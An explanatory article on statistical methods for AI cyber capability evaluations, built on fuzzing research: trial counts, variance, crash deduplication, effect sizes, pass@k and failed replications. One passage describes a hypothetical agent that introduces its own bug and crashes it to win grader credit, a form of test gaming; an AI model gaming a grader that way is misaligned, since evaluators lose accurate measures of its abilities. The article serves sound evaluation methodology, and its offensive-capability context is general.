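# Statistical rigor in AI cyber capability evaluations: lessons from fuzzing research

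## Fuzzers, AI hacking tests and repeated trials

Fuzzing finds software bugs by running a program on very large numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. The method is crude but effective. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, has found over 13,000 vulnerabilities since 2016.

An AI cyber capability evaluation measures how well an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, or help defend against attackers. AI developers and government institutes run these evaluations, partly to judge whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

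Fuzzers and AI models both make random choices, so a single attempt gives only one of the many results that the same set-up could have produced. Fuzzing researchers have already had trouble with this. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), Klees, Ruef and colleagues audited 32 fuzzing papers and found problems in the experiments of every one. To see whether AI cyber testing has the same problems, readers need a rough idea of how both kinds of test work and a little statistics.

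### How a fuzzer works

A fuzzer usually starts from a few sample files, called "seeds". It picks one, mutates it (for example, by changing or inserting some bytes), runs the target program on the result and records what happened. If the program did something new, the fuzzer keeps the mutated file so it can mutate it further. It repeats these steps until it reaches some goal or runs out of time.

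The meaning of "new" depends on what the fuzzer can observe. A "black box" fuzzer records only whether the program crashed. A "grey box" fuzzer also records which parts of the program's code ran on each input. Code coverage is the number of blocks of code, or jumps between blocks, that the inputs have reached so far.

A toy example in the documentation of *libFuzzer*, a fuzzer from the widely used compiler project LLVM, shows why coverage helps. The target program crashes only if its input begins with "HI!". Three bytes have about 16.8 million possible values, so random guessing would be slow. But the program checks one character at a time. An input that starts with "H" reaches a new line of code, so the fuzzer keeps it and then only has to find the "I". This replaces one search through 16.8 million combinations with roughly three searches through 256 values each.

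*On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing* (2025), however, describes a crashing input as only a "potential" bug, which a human must still inspect. Because thousands of different inputs may crash a program through the same mistake in its code, researchers need crash deduplication, which groups crashes so that each bug counts once.

A program can also read memory it shouldn't and keep running without crashing. Sanitizers are compiler tools that catch such errors by inserting checks at risky operations and forcing a crash, with an error report, when a check fails. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, for instance, detects accesses outside the bounds of a block of memory and uses of memory that the program has already released. It typically makes the program run about half as fast.

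Two runs of the same fuzzer on the same program differ because the mutations are random. By default, libFuzzer generates a new random seed for each run (a number used to initialize its random choices, unrelated to the seed files). Early luck then widens the difference between runs, because a run that gets past an obstacle in its first minutes can spend the remaining hours exploring the code behind it.

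Results can vary widely between runs of the same fuzzer. Klees and colleagues ran a popular fuzzer called AFL and a modified version, AFLFast, on a small program named nm. Over 30 runs each, the median number of crashing inputs found was 400 for AFL and close to 1,250 for AFLFast. But one AFL run found just over 1,200 and one AFLFast run found around 800, so comparing only those two runs would have favored AFL.

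### How an AI agent takes a hacking test

A language model only produces text, so testers wrap it in a scaffold, software that passes its commands to a computer and gives it tools, memory and instructions. The model and scaffold together are called the "agent". *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual loop. The model reads its memory and writes a command, the command runs in an isolated Linux environment, and the output is added to memory. This repeats until the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit.

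That limit is often a token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write in one trial. A token is a short chunk of text, often a word or part of one. Budgets have become very large. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) with caps of 50 million tokens per trial for short puzzles and 100 million for a simulated network. The testers ran five trials per task. A model cannot process that much text at once, so the scaffold periodically replaces the older part of the record with a summary that the model writes.

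At the end comes an automatic grader. What it checks depends on the kind of task, and three kinds matter here.

A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a security puzzle in which an agent has to recover a secret string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system. The grader compares the agent's answer with the flag and gives 1 or 0. The score is hard to dispute but coarse, since an agent that failed at the last step scores the same as one that never got started. Zhang and colleagues therefore also split each task into subtasks with their own questions and answers.

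In a vulnerability-reproduction task, the agent receives the code of a real program and a description of a bug that its developers have since fixed, and must produce an input that triggers the bug. CyberGym, the largest benchmark of this type when Wang and colleagues published it, runs the input on the program before and after the fix. The agent succeeds only if the input causes a sanitizer crash in the old version and none in the fixed one. CyberGym takes its bugs from OSS-Fuzz and grades with sanitizers built for fuzzers.

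A cyber range is a simulated network in which the agent must chain many steps together. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a range that simulates an attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates it would take a human 20 hours. The grader can count the steps an agent completes as well as full takeovers.

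Agents' runs differ for much the same reason as fuzzers' runs do. A model picks each token at random from a list of candidates weighted by probability, and an early difference changes the input for every later token. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 trials by coding agents on a benchmark of 500 software repairs, with ten full passes for each of twelve set-ups. Runs of the same agent on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. The gap in overall score between a set-up's best and worst passes ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

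A model's "temperature" controls how random its choice of tokens is, and at zero the model always takes the most likely token. Bjarnason and colleagues set the temperature to zero and the results still varied, because rounding and the way servers batch requests introduce small differences. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) also lists sources of variation outside the model, including tool errors, timeouts and retry policies.

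These were coding agents, not hacking agents, and they were tested on 500 tasks. Luck on single tasks partly averages out over that many. It averages out less over a suite of 40 or 70 tasks, so scores there should, if anything, vary more from run to run.

### Chance error and systematic error

All of this is chance error, a gap between the measured score and the true one that shrinks as trials accumulate. Halving it takes four times as many trials. Systematic error does not shrink with more trials, because something in the set-up skews every trial in the same direction.

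The token budget is a good example. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of the institute's tasks yielded only when the testers raised the cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A thousand trials per task at the lower cap would have given a beautifully precise estimate of the wrong number, at least for anyone worried about an attacker with money to spend. (The money is not even that much. AISI put the average cost of a trial at the higher cap at around $10, though the bill grows quickly over many tasks and repeats.)

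Other systematic errors push scores up. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of solutions that an agent can look up online during the test. It also describes a hypothetical agent that writes its own testing program, crashes it through a bug the agent introduced, and gets credit for a discovery because the grader checks only for a crash.

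Chance error itself has two sources, and it pays to keep them apart. One is how each run happened to go. The other is which tasks the testers happened to choose, since a different set of puzzles of the same general sort would have given a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the variance of a benchmark score as the sum of these two parts. With n tasks and K trials of each,

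Var(score) = (V_tasks + V_runs / K) / n

where V_tasks measures how much the true success rate varies from task to task, and V_runs is the average variance of a single trial on a given task. Repeating trials (raising K) shrinks only the second term. Adding tasks (raising n) shrinks both.

Miller works through a case in which the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. V_tasks is then 1/12 and V_runs is 1/6, so repeating trials can remove at most two-thirds of the variance. For 40 tasks, the number in Cybench, the formula gives a 95% margin of error of about ±15 percentage points with one trial per task, ±11 with five and ±9 with infinitely many. These figures assume that the tasks are independent draws from a larger pool, which is optimistic. CyberGym's 1,507 tasks come from only 188 software projects, and bugs in the same project may well be similar in difficulty. Miller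 found that allowing for such groups tripled the margin of error on one reading-comprehension benchmark.

Whether the choice of tasks matters depends on the question. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on exactly the tasks tested, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider universe of similar tasks. For benchmark accuracy, the tasks are fixed and the only uncertainty comes from random variation between runs. But people who worry about AI hacking rarely care about 40 particular puzzles. The cyber range is the extreme case because it tests only one network. Repeated trials on The Last Ones can establish how often a model takes over that network, but not how much the result would change on another.

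### Four statistical terms and one small example

Suppose agent A succeeds in 3 of 10 trials at some task, and agent B in 6 of 10. Is B better?

The **effect size** is how large the difference is, here 30 percentage points. That would matter a good deal if it were real.

A **confidence interval** is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated experiments, usually 95%. With ten trials each, the exact method gives 7% to 65% for A's success rate and 26% to 88% for B's, so both rates are still very uncertain.

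The **p-value** is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two agents were equally good. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives 0.37, so equally good agents would show such a gap more than a third of the time. Researchers conventionally want a p-value below 0.05 before they call a difference "statistically significant". The calculation assumes that the agents are equally good, so the p-value is not the probability that the difference is a fluke. It is easy to misread that way, and even Klees and colleagues loosely describe a statistical test as giving the likelihood that a difference is real.

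The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the agents perform equally well either, because the experiment had low **power**, the probability of detecting a difference of a given size when it exists. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, an experiment with ten trials per agent would reach significance only about 12% of the time, so a non-significant result was likely even if the agents differed that much. To reach 80% power, a common target, the testers would need roughly 40 to 50 trials of each agent.

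Very large experiments can lead to the opposite mistake, because a difference of half a point can be statistically significant but too small to matter in practice. Reports should therefore include both the effect size and the p-value.

### Success in several tries

The success rate of a single trial goes by the name pass@1. An attacker who can try again may care more about pass@k, the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator that most researchers now use. Run n trials of a task, where n is at least k, and count the successes, c. Then

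pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain nothing but failures. For a whole benchmark one averages the result over the tasks.

With n = 10 trials, c = 3 successes and k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five trials, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only failures. So pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

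Chen and colleagues show that the simpler method of treating 30% as the true success rate and computing 1 − 0.7⁵, which gives 83%, is biased. Averaged over many repetitions of the experiment, its estimates are too low, while those from their estimator are correct.

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a particular case. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The confidence interval for its success rate on a single attempt runs from 7% to 65%. The corresponding range for at least one success in five independent attempts is 29% to over 99%, so the 92% estimate is much less certain than it looks.

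The choice of k can also change the result substantially. One of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on a single try and 52.9% at least once in five tries, but only 15.5% on all five. The lowest figure is relevant to a defender who needs an agent to work every time, while the highest may be relevant to an attacker if failed attempts have no consequences. Repeated failures do no harm on AISI's ranges, which do not penalize actions that would set off security alerts, but they might on a well-guarded network.

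### The four suspected flaws

Four problems raised in the 2018 audit of fuzzing may also affect AI cyber testing: too few trials, ignored variance, miscounted bugs and overfitted benchmarks (ones to which developers have tuned their tools, knowingly or not). Running more trials would fix the first problem and make the variance visible, but it would not correct miscounted bugs or overfitted benchmarks, because those are systematic errors.

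Readers of any published result about an AI model's hacking or defensive skill can ask whether the testers ran enough trials to support the reported difference or success rate, and whether they stated how much the results varied or only gave an average. Readers can also ask whether each counted success was a distinct bug and the one the task was about, and whether the model would score as well on tasks that neither it nor its developers had seen.

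## The 2018 audit of fuzzing experiments

Most fuzzing papers make the same kind of claim. The researchers have changed some part of an existing fuzzer, they run the old and new versions on a few programs, and the new one finds more. Klees and colleagues wanted to know how much such comparisons are worth. They read 32 papers from 2012 to 2018, then spent more than 50,000 CPU hours on experiments of their own to see whether the shortcuts in those papers could lead to a wrong verdict. (A CPU hour is one processor core running for an hour.)

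The audit started from ten influential papers at leading security conferences and followed citations to and from them. The sample isn't random, but any bias probably makes the field look better than it is, because weak papers are less likely to be found through citations.

### What the 32 papers reported

| What the audit looked for | Papers (of 32) |
|---|---|
| More than one trial per set-up | 15 |
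| Confidence intervals for the results | 3 |
| A statistical test of the difference | 0 |
| Seed files used but not described | 19 |
| Some or all trials of six hours or less | 11 |
| Main results counted in known bugs | 6 |

In the other 17 papers, the researchers never mention the number of trials, and Klees and colleagues assume they ran one. Researchers who ran several trials ran between three and 100, and most compared only the averages. The zero for statistical tests comes from *Fuzzing and how to evaluate it*, a later talk by Hicks (2020), one of the auditors.

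Time limits ranged from five minutes to several weeks, and most papers gave no reason. Several researchers who used the LAVA-M benchmark chose five hours, possibly just because its creators had.

Only six papers relied mainly on ground truth, where the researchers knew which bug caused each crash (the audit's own table seems to show seven). About eight more used it for some of their results, often in a case study. Most of the rest counted crashing inputs and used an automatic rule to remove duplicates. The papers also chose their test programs haphazardly. The median paper used seven real programs, and even the most popular set, the binutils developer tools, appeared in only four papers, which did not all use the same version.

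None of this proves that any particular result was wrong. A researcher who runs each fuzzer once may still pick the better one, but readers can't tell from one run whether the choice was right.

### The Mann-Whitney U test and the A12 effect size

Klees and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney U test to compare two fuzzers over many runs, as Arcuri and Briand advise in *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms*. The test uses only the order of the results.

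Suppose a new and an old fuzzer each get five runs on the same program, with these numbers of crashes:

- New: 9, 12, 14, 15, 20
- Old: 7, 8, 10, 11, 13

First, compare every new run with every old run, which makes 25 pairs. The new run with 9 crashes beats two of the old runs (7 and 8), the one with 12 beats four, and the other three beat all five. That is 2 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 21 wins, and this number is U. (A tie would count as half a win.)

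The p-value measures how surprising a U of 21 would be if the fuzzers were equally good. In that case, the ten results would fall in a random order, so the 252 ways to choose which five places belong to the new fuzzer would be equally likely. Twelve of them give a U of 21 or more, and another twelve give a U of 4 or less, which would favor the old fuzzer just as strongly. The p-value is therefore 24/252, or about 0.095, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

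A12 is U divided by the number of pairs, here 21/25 = 0.84. It estimates the probability that a random run of the new fuzzer beats a random run of the old one, so 0.5 means no difference. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (Paaßen, Surminski et al., 2021) follows the usual convention that 0.56 is a small effect, 0.64 a medium one and 0.71 a large one. By that convention, the invented fuzzer shows a large effect, but it isn't statistically significant because five runs each give the test little power. With ten runs each and the same A12, the p-value would be about 0.01.

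Because the test uses only the order of the runs, one extreme run can't determine the result. If the new fuzzer's best run had found 2,000 crashes instead of 20, its average would jump from 14 to 410, but U would still be 21. The better-known t-test assumes that results follow a bell curve, and crash counts often don't.

A12 measures how often one fuzzer outperforms another, but not by how much. A fuzzer whose every run found one more crash than the other fuzzer's best run would score a perfect 1. A report therefore needs to include the medians as well.

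But medians alone can mislead. Hicks compares two dice, one that rolls 6, 6, 1, 1, 6 and one that always rolls 4. The first has a median of 6 and the second a median of 4, yet both average 4. When each of the first die's five rolls is paired with each of the second's, the first is higher in 15 of the 25 pairs. That gives an A12 of 0.6, which is far from statistically significant with so few rolls.

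The number of runs also limits how small the p-value can get. With three runs of each fuzzer, there are only 20 possible orderings of new and old runs. Even if every new run beats every old one, the p-value is 2/20, or 0.1, so this test cannot reach 0.05.

### AFL against AFLFast

Klees and colleagues compared AFL with AFLFast, a modified version that spends more effort on program paths that few inputs reach. They took five programs from earlier papers: the binutils tools nm, objdump and cxxfilt, an image converter called gif2png, and the video software FFmpeg. Each run lasted 24 hours, and they generally ran each set-up at least 30 times. All runs on a given program used the same machine to keep the comparison fair. They counted the crashes that AFL classed as "unique".

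With an empty seed file, AFLFast did clearly better than AFL on the three binutils tools. On nm, its median was about three times AFL's, with a p-value below 10⁻¹³. This roughly matched what AFLFast's creators had reported, and these were the three programs in which they had found crashes.

Neither fuzzer was clearly better on the other two programs. On gif2png, AFLFast's median was 51 crashes against AFL's 39, but the difference could be luck (p = 0.068). On FFmpeg, AFL's median was slightly higher, 382.5 to 369.5 (p = 0.38). As on nm, a single pair of runs could still have suggested a clear winner. AFL's best run on FFmpeg found 550 crashes, while AFLFast's worst found 150.

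Klees and colleagues then replaced the empty seed file with a small valid one. For nm, they used a compiled "hello world" program. AFLFast's lead on nm disappeared, with medians of 24 and 23 (p = 0.83).

The results on FFmpeg were even stranger. AFL with its coverage feedback turned off, which makes it a black box fuzzer, found no crashes when it started from an empty file. When it started from a short computer-generated video, it found 5,000, while normal AFL found 102 and AFLFast found 129. Coverage feedback therefore looked either essential or harmful, depending on the starting file.

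A paper also needs to say more about its seed than that it was valid. AFL and AFLFast found around 100 crashes each from the generated video, but fewer than five from a real sample video. On cxxfilt, however, the seed hardly mattered.

The empty file did surprisingly well in these experiments, but that may not be typical. Paaßen and colleagues later tested fuzzers on small programs with one known bug each. AFL did significantly better with sample files on 12 programs and with an empty file on six. These results support testing several seeds more than choosing any particular one.

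**Time limits.** The clearest reversal came on nm with three sample files as seeds. After six hours, no AFL run had found a single crash and AFLFast's median was 4. After 24 hours, AFL had 14 and AFLFast had 8. Both differences were highly significant, so a careful researcher could have published either conclusion with an excellent p-value. (The audit's introduction gives this result the wrong way round, and a checklist for practitioners, Trail of Bits' *How to Spot Good Fuzzing Research* (2018), repeats the slip.)

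On gif2png, AFL's median was still zero after 13 hours but had risen to 40 after 20 hours. Bugs often cluster in one part of a program, and a fuzzer finds none of them until it reaches that part.

All these results, however, rely on counts of "unique" crashes, a measure that Klees and colleagues went on to discredit. They accept that the effects of seeds and time limits might be smaller or larger if one counted bugs instead. The experiments show that a conclusion based on crashes can flip, which matters because so many papers relied on crashes, but they do not show how often a conclusion based on bugs would.

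### Two rules for spotting duplicate crashes

AFL uses code coverage to identify duplicate crashes. It records each jump between blocks of code that an input causes. A crash counts as unique if the input caused a jump that no earlier crashing input had caused, or did not cause a jump that all of them had.

The idea is that different bugs should lie on different paths, but many paths can lead to one bug. Klees and colleagues describe a program that always crashes in the same function, but first takes one of two branches, depending on whether the input starts with an "a". AFL would report two unique crashes for this one bug, and a real program may have thousands of branches before the faulty line.

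The other common rule is stack hashing. While a program runs, the computer keeps a list, the call stack, of the functions that have started but not finished. After a crash, a tool condenses the most recent entries on the list, usually three to five, into a short code called a hash. Crashes with the same hash count as the same bug.

The difficulty here is deciding how many entries to use. Suppose a function called format corrupts a string and passes it to prepare, which passes it to output, where the program crashes. Two other functions, f and g, both call format.

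- With three entries (output, prepare, format), the tool correctly sees one bug.
- With five entries, the list includes f or g, so the tool sees two bugs.
- With two entries, the tool can no longer see format. If some other faulty function also damages text before passing it to prepare, the tool merges two real bugs into one.

No fixed number of stack frames is right for every bug. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), a survey of the field, describes stack hashing as one of the oldest and most widely used methods for deduplicating crashes. It adds that no known study had directly tested the method's assumption that similar crashes come from similar bugs.

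### Nine bugs behind 57,000 crashes

To test both rules, Klees and colleagues needed to know which bug had caused each crash. They had fuzzed a version of cxxfilt that was several years old, and its developers had since fixed most of its bugs. So the team built 812 versions of the program, one for each relevant change to its code, and ran all 57,142 crashing inputs on every version. If an input stopped causing a crash after a certain fix, they attributed the crash to the bug that the fix had removed.

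This could go wrong in two ways. A change to the program might hide a crash without fixing the bug, so they built every version with sanitizers, which would still flag many such bugs. A single change might also fix several bugs, so they read each relevant change. They had to split only one, a large batch that contained five separate fixes.

Almost all of the 57,142 "unique" crashes came from nine bugs. Ninety-eight inputs still crashed the newest version, and four stopped crashing for no reason the team could find.

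The audit found that AFL's rule overcounted bugs by a factor of more than 6,000. That figure somewhat overstates AFL's error, because AFL applies its rule separately in each run, and pooling the runs counts the same path again whenever another run finds it. The overcount within a single run was still large. From an empty seed, AFL's median on cxxfilt was about 540 unique crashes and AFLFast's was 1,400, but no run found more than eight bugs.

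The overcount was much larger for some bugs than for others, so crashes were a poor basis for comparing fuzzers. Three of the nine bugs produced about 98% of the crashes, while the rarest produced only two. Every run found the three common bugs, so the crash totals mostly measured how many times a fuzzer had hit bugs that its rival had also found.

The evidence that AFLFast outperforms AFL on cxxfilt seemed overwhelming when the researchers counted crashes, but was borderline when they counted bugs in the same runs. The p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.066, just above the 0.05 significance threshold, though AFLFast still found slightly more bugs per run.

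Stack hashing did much better but still overcounted bugs by a factor of 66. Using three entries from the call stack, it produced 595 hashes for the nine bugs, including 362 for a single bug.

Stack hashing also grouped crashes from different bugs together. About 16% of the hashes belonged to more than one bug, so a tool that kept one crash per hash could discard the only evidence of a real bug. The rarest bug caused two crashes with different hashes, and both hashes also matched crashes from other bugs. Because stack hashing splits some bugs and merges others, dividing its count by a typical factor would not correct it.

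These results all come from one program, and Klees and colleagues say it remains open whether other programs behave the same way. They cite a parallel study by van Tonder and colleagues, which tested different programs, also with patches as ground truth, and also found that both rules tend to overcount. But van Tonder and colleagues generated their crashes by altering inputs already known to crash the program, so their study does not measure how large the overcount is in ordinary fuzzing.

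Patches are not a perfect guide either. Klees and colleagues admit that what counts as one bug is partly a matter of judgment, and a different reader of the code might have found eight bugs or twelve, but that difference is small compared with an error of several hundred or several thousand. *FuzzerAid* (2022), a later attempt to group crashes better, also uses patches as ground truth, and CyberGym's check on AI agents uses much the same idea.

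### The recommendations

Klees and colleagues recommend running several trials and comparing the fuzzers with a statistical test. They advise researchers to use a range of programs with known bugs and count how many each fuzzer finds, with code coverage as a secondary measure. Researchers should also describe their seeds and try more than one, including the empty file. Runs should last at least 24 hours unless there is a good reason for less, and the paper should plot the results over time so that readers can see whether one fuzzer overtook another.

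The audit used 30 trials in its own experiments but did not specify how many others should run. Trail of Bits turned this into a rule of "at least 30 runs", and Paaßen and colleagues wrongly list 30 among the audit's recommendations. Schloegel and colleagues found that other researchers had taken "a sufficient number of trials" to mean anything from three to 20. Böhme (2025) reproduces their passage in *Benchmarks are our measure of progress. Or are they?*.

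Klees and colleagues also wanted the field to agree on a benchmark, but were not satisfied with the existing ones. The Cyber Grand Challenge set, from a contest run by the US defense research agency DARPA, had 296 programs with deliberate bugs. The programs averaged only 1,774 lines of code, and some researchers had used just 126, 63 or 17 of them. LAVA-M had four programs with artificial bugs, including one with more than 2,000. These bugs followed such a simple pattern that fairly basic techniques could find them all.

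A fuzzer tuned to that pattern would score very well but might be no better on real software. To guard against this, the audit suggests changing part of the benchmark often or holding regular contests on programs nobody has seen beforehand.

### Is it worth the computing time?

The obvious objection to the recommendations is that they make experiments slower and more complicated. *The Fuzzing Hype-Train*, an article that supports them, concedes this. Comparing two fuzzers on five programs, with 30 runs of 24 hours each, takes 7,200 CPU hours for one choice of seed. *The Unbearable Randomness of Fuzzing*, by Zhang, Malmain and colleagues, describes a larger comparison of five fuzzers on 23 programs, with 20 runs each, that would take 55,200 CPU hours, or more than six years on a single core.

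Paaßen and colleagues tested whether fewer or shorter runs would be enough. They ran AFL and related fuzzers on 42 programs for over 280,000 CPU hours. AFL was clearly ahead of AFLFast in the overall ranking after ten runs, but the two were level after 30. Time limits below eight hours could also mislead. When computing time is limited, they recommend shortening the runs rather than doing fewer of them. That seems sensible, although their programs came from the Cyber Grand Challenge and were simpler than most real software, for which eight hours may not be enough.

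How many runs are enough depends mainly on the size of the difference. Zhang, Malmain and colleagues use a standard formula for planning a Mann-Whitney test. For a 5% threshold and 80% power, it comes to roughly

runs per fuzzer = 1.3 / (A12 − 0.5)²

Detecting an A12 of 0.71, the bottom of the "large" range, takes about 30 runs of each fuzzer. A medium effect of 0.64 takes about 67, and a small one of 0.56 takes more than 360. Thirty runs is therefore reasonable for detecting large effects but far too few for small ones.

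Zhang, Malmain and colleagues applied this kind of calculation to past experiments with 11 fuzzers, using code coverage as the measure. For about 55% of the pairs of fuzzers, 20 runs would have been enough to detect a difference. For about 15%, even the hundred or more runs available were too few. The researchers recommend starting with a small pilot experiment to find the programs on which fuzzers differ most clearly, rather than having everyone run thousands of trials. This would save a lot of time, but programs chosen in that way will tend to exaggerate the differences that users would see elsewhere.

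Counting known bugs has another drawback. A run may find only a handful, so the count is too coarse to show small differences between fuzzers. Many researchers therefore prefer code coverage, which changes with almost every run. Böhme presents an experiment with ten fuzzers and 24 programs in which fuzzers that covered more code generally found more bugs. But even where two fuzzers differed significantly on both measures, the one that covered more code found fewer bugs on 10 to 15% of the programs. Coverage is a useful substitute for bug counts, but it isn't reliable enough to show which of two closely matched fuzzers is better.

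### Is statistical significance the right goal?

Crump (2025), in *What the hell are we doing?*, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that statistical significance in fuzzing is too easy to get. Crump helped run a competition in which one entry did better on three programs and the other on four, and both showed significant improvements by the usual tests. Crump thought the interesting question was what each fuzzer did well and why, and that a contest for the best fuzzer overall obscures it.

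This claim and the finding that 20 runs often can't separate two fuzzers are mostly about different cases, so they conflict less than they appear to. Fuzzers with very different designs are often easy to tell apart. Zhang, Malmain and colleagues had the most trouble separating close relatives, and on every program they examined, 20 runs could not separate at least one pair from the AFL family. Many new fuzzers are close relatives of an old one, so the test is still needed.

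Crump's argument about what the test can't do is stronger, because a low p-value doesn't protect against systematic error. Two of the fuzzers in one competition entry came from papers with subtle errors in their experiments. When researchers corrected the errors, the improvements shrank by at least half but were still statistically significant.

### Is a new bug proof enough?

Some researchers skip all of this and run their fuzzer on popular software, offering the new bugs it finds as evidence. This is appealing because a new bug in a real program is useful to find, it can't come from tuning to a benchmark, and the developers can confirm it.

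The blog post *The CompSci's Guide To NOT Finding Bugs* argues that such bugs are not scientific evidence at all, partly because nobody knows how many bugs the fuzzer missed. Finding nine new bugs would be an excellent result if the programs contained only nine, but a poor one if they contained a million.

Running the old fuzzer alongside the new one doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the old fuzzer can find 90 bugs in some program, and the new one can find 19, including ten of those 90. The old fuzzer is better. But if it is popular, people have probably used it already and the developers have fixed all 90. A researcher who now runs both will find nine bugs with the new fuzzer and none with the old one, and will wrongly conclude that the new one is better.

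Incentives are also a problem. Volunteer developers do much of the work of sorting the reports, and if they miss that two describe the same bug, the researcher's bug count goes up.

The post goes too far when it says new bugs are no evidence at all. One confirmed example is enough to show that a fuzzer can find a real, previously unknown bug, and no p-value is needed. But fuzzing papers usually claim that one tool is better than another, and a list of new bugs is very weak support for that claim.

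## Fuzzing after the audit: replications and shared benchmarks

The audit became the most influential guide to fuzzing experiments. To see whether researchers followed it, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, collected 289 fuzzing papers accepted by seven leading conferences between 2018 and 2023. They closely read a random sample of 150 and tried to reproduce results from eight papers.

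### What changed in 150 papers

| Practice | 2018 audit (32 papers) | 2024 review (150 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical test of the difference | 0% | 37% |
| No number of trials given | 53% | 14% |
| Some measure of uncertainty | 9% | 27% |
| No details of the seed files | 59% | 50% |

The comparison is rough because the two reviews used slightly different definitions. On uncertainty, for example, the audit's figure covers only confidence intervals, while the later review's also includes standard deviations. Even so, statistical tests clearly became more common, and far fewer papers failed to report the number of trials. Most papers (56%) also ran at least one experiment for the recommended 24 hours. But papers failed to disclose their seeds almost as often as before, even though the audit had shown that a different seed could eliminate AFLFast's advantage.

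Many of the new statistical tests were weak. Of the 55 papers that used the Mann-Whitney test, 22 had five or fewer runs per fuzzer. With three runs each, the test cannot reach significance, and with five, the new fuzzer has to outperform the other in at least 23 of the 25 pairs of runs. Overall, 55% of the papers used fewer than ten trials in at least one experiment, and 88% gave no effect size. Nine of the 150 papers date from 2018, too early for most of their authors to have read the audit, but excluding them would barely change these figures.

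The choice of test programs was as haphazard as before. The 150 papers used 753 different programs, 76% of which appeared in only one paper.

Many papers also still offered new bugs as evidence, usually by counting CVEs, the public identification numbers for software vulnerabilities. Schloegel and colleagues checked 339 CVEs from 35 papers and found that developers had fixed or acknowledged only 43%. Developers had ignored another 20%, sometimes because they had abandoned the project years before, and 11% were duplicates or not bugs. The details of the remaining 26% were still secret, so the share of real bugs may be higher than 43%.

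### Two results that did not hold up

Schloegel and colleagues chose the eight papers partly because something in the experiments had caught their attention, so the sample can't be used to estimate what share of fuzzing papers is wrong. It does show what kinds of mistakes get past reviewers at the best conferences.

DARWIN is a version of AFL that uses an evolutionary algorithm to adjust how often it applies each type of mutation. The DARWIN paper, which won an award at a major security conference in 2023, reported that the fuzzer had the highest median coverage on 15 of 19 programs. When Schloegel and colleagues repeated the comparison, DARWIN was significantly ahead on only four of 18, and its overall lead over AFL was 1.73%. One reason may be that the original experiment ran a rival fuzzer, MOpt, with some of its mutations accidentally disabled. MOpt did much better in the new experiment.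 The original runs lasted only six hours, but the results did not reproduce at six hours either.

Schloegel and colleagues then built a copy of DARWIN that set the mutation frequencies at random and changed them at regular intervals. They found no significant difference between this copy and the real DARWIN. The experiment might have missed a small benefit from the evolutionary algorithm, but nobody has shown that the algorithm helps. DARWIN's small lead over AFL could come from some other change to the code. More runs against AFL would not have revealed this, because the original experiment had no version of DARWIN without the evolutionary algorithm.

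MemLock, a fuzzer from 2020, looks for inputs that make a program run out of memory. The MemLock paper did not mention that its tests on one program, flex, used a lowered limit on the size of the call stack, which makes such crashes easier to cause. With the normal limit, MemLock no longer found the crashes that the paper claimed.

The MemLock paper also relied on AFL's count of "unique" crashes. Schloegel and colleagues traced the crashes in three programs back to the underlying bugs. MemLock had far more unique crashes than AFL, but it found three bugs and AFL found four. MemLock favors inputs with deeply nested function calls, which probably produces many different paths to the same bug. The paper's 26 CVEs also include duplicates, since six of them describe a single bug that the program's developers never acknowledged.

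In a third case, the paper on FuzzJIT, a fuzzer for browsers' JavaScript engines, reported that FuzzJIT achieved 16 to 33% more coverage than another fuzzer, Fuzzilli. When Schloegel and colleagues repeated the comparison, FuzzJIT achieved 2 to 12% less coverage than Fuzzilli. They suspect that the original comparison used an outdated version of Fuzzilli.

### How LAVA-M rewarded one trick

A shared benchmark should prevent some of these problems, because everyone uses the same programs and list of bugs, but it can also mislead a whole field. LAVA-M, the artificial benchmark that the audit criticized, is an example.

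According to *NEUZZ* (2018), each of LAVA-M's 2,265 bugs occurs only if four bytes of the input match a particular value, out of 256⁴ (about 4.3 billion) possible values. Coverage feedback doesn't help here as it did in the "HI!" example, because the program compares all four bytes at once, so guessing the first one correctly doesn't increase coverage. In an experiment described in *SAVIOR* (2019), every fuzzer reached the code containing the bugs almost immediately, but AFL could trigger hardly any of them, while fuzzers with special techniques for such comparisons could.

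One such technique modifies the program so that the fuzzer can detect each correct byte separately. It then needs about 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses instead of 4.3 billion. NEUZZ, a fuzzer that uses a neural network, used a custom compiler step to handle LAVA-M's checks and found more bugs than the official list contains.

The trick is legitimate and useful, since many file formats contain fixed values that a program checks. But LAVA-M tests the same trick 2,265 times, so a high score shows little beyond a fuzzer's ability to get past four-byte comparisons.

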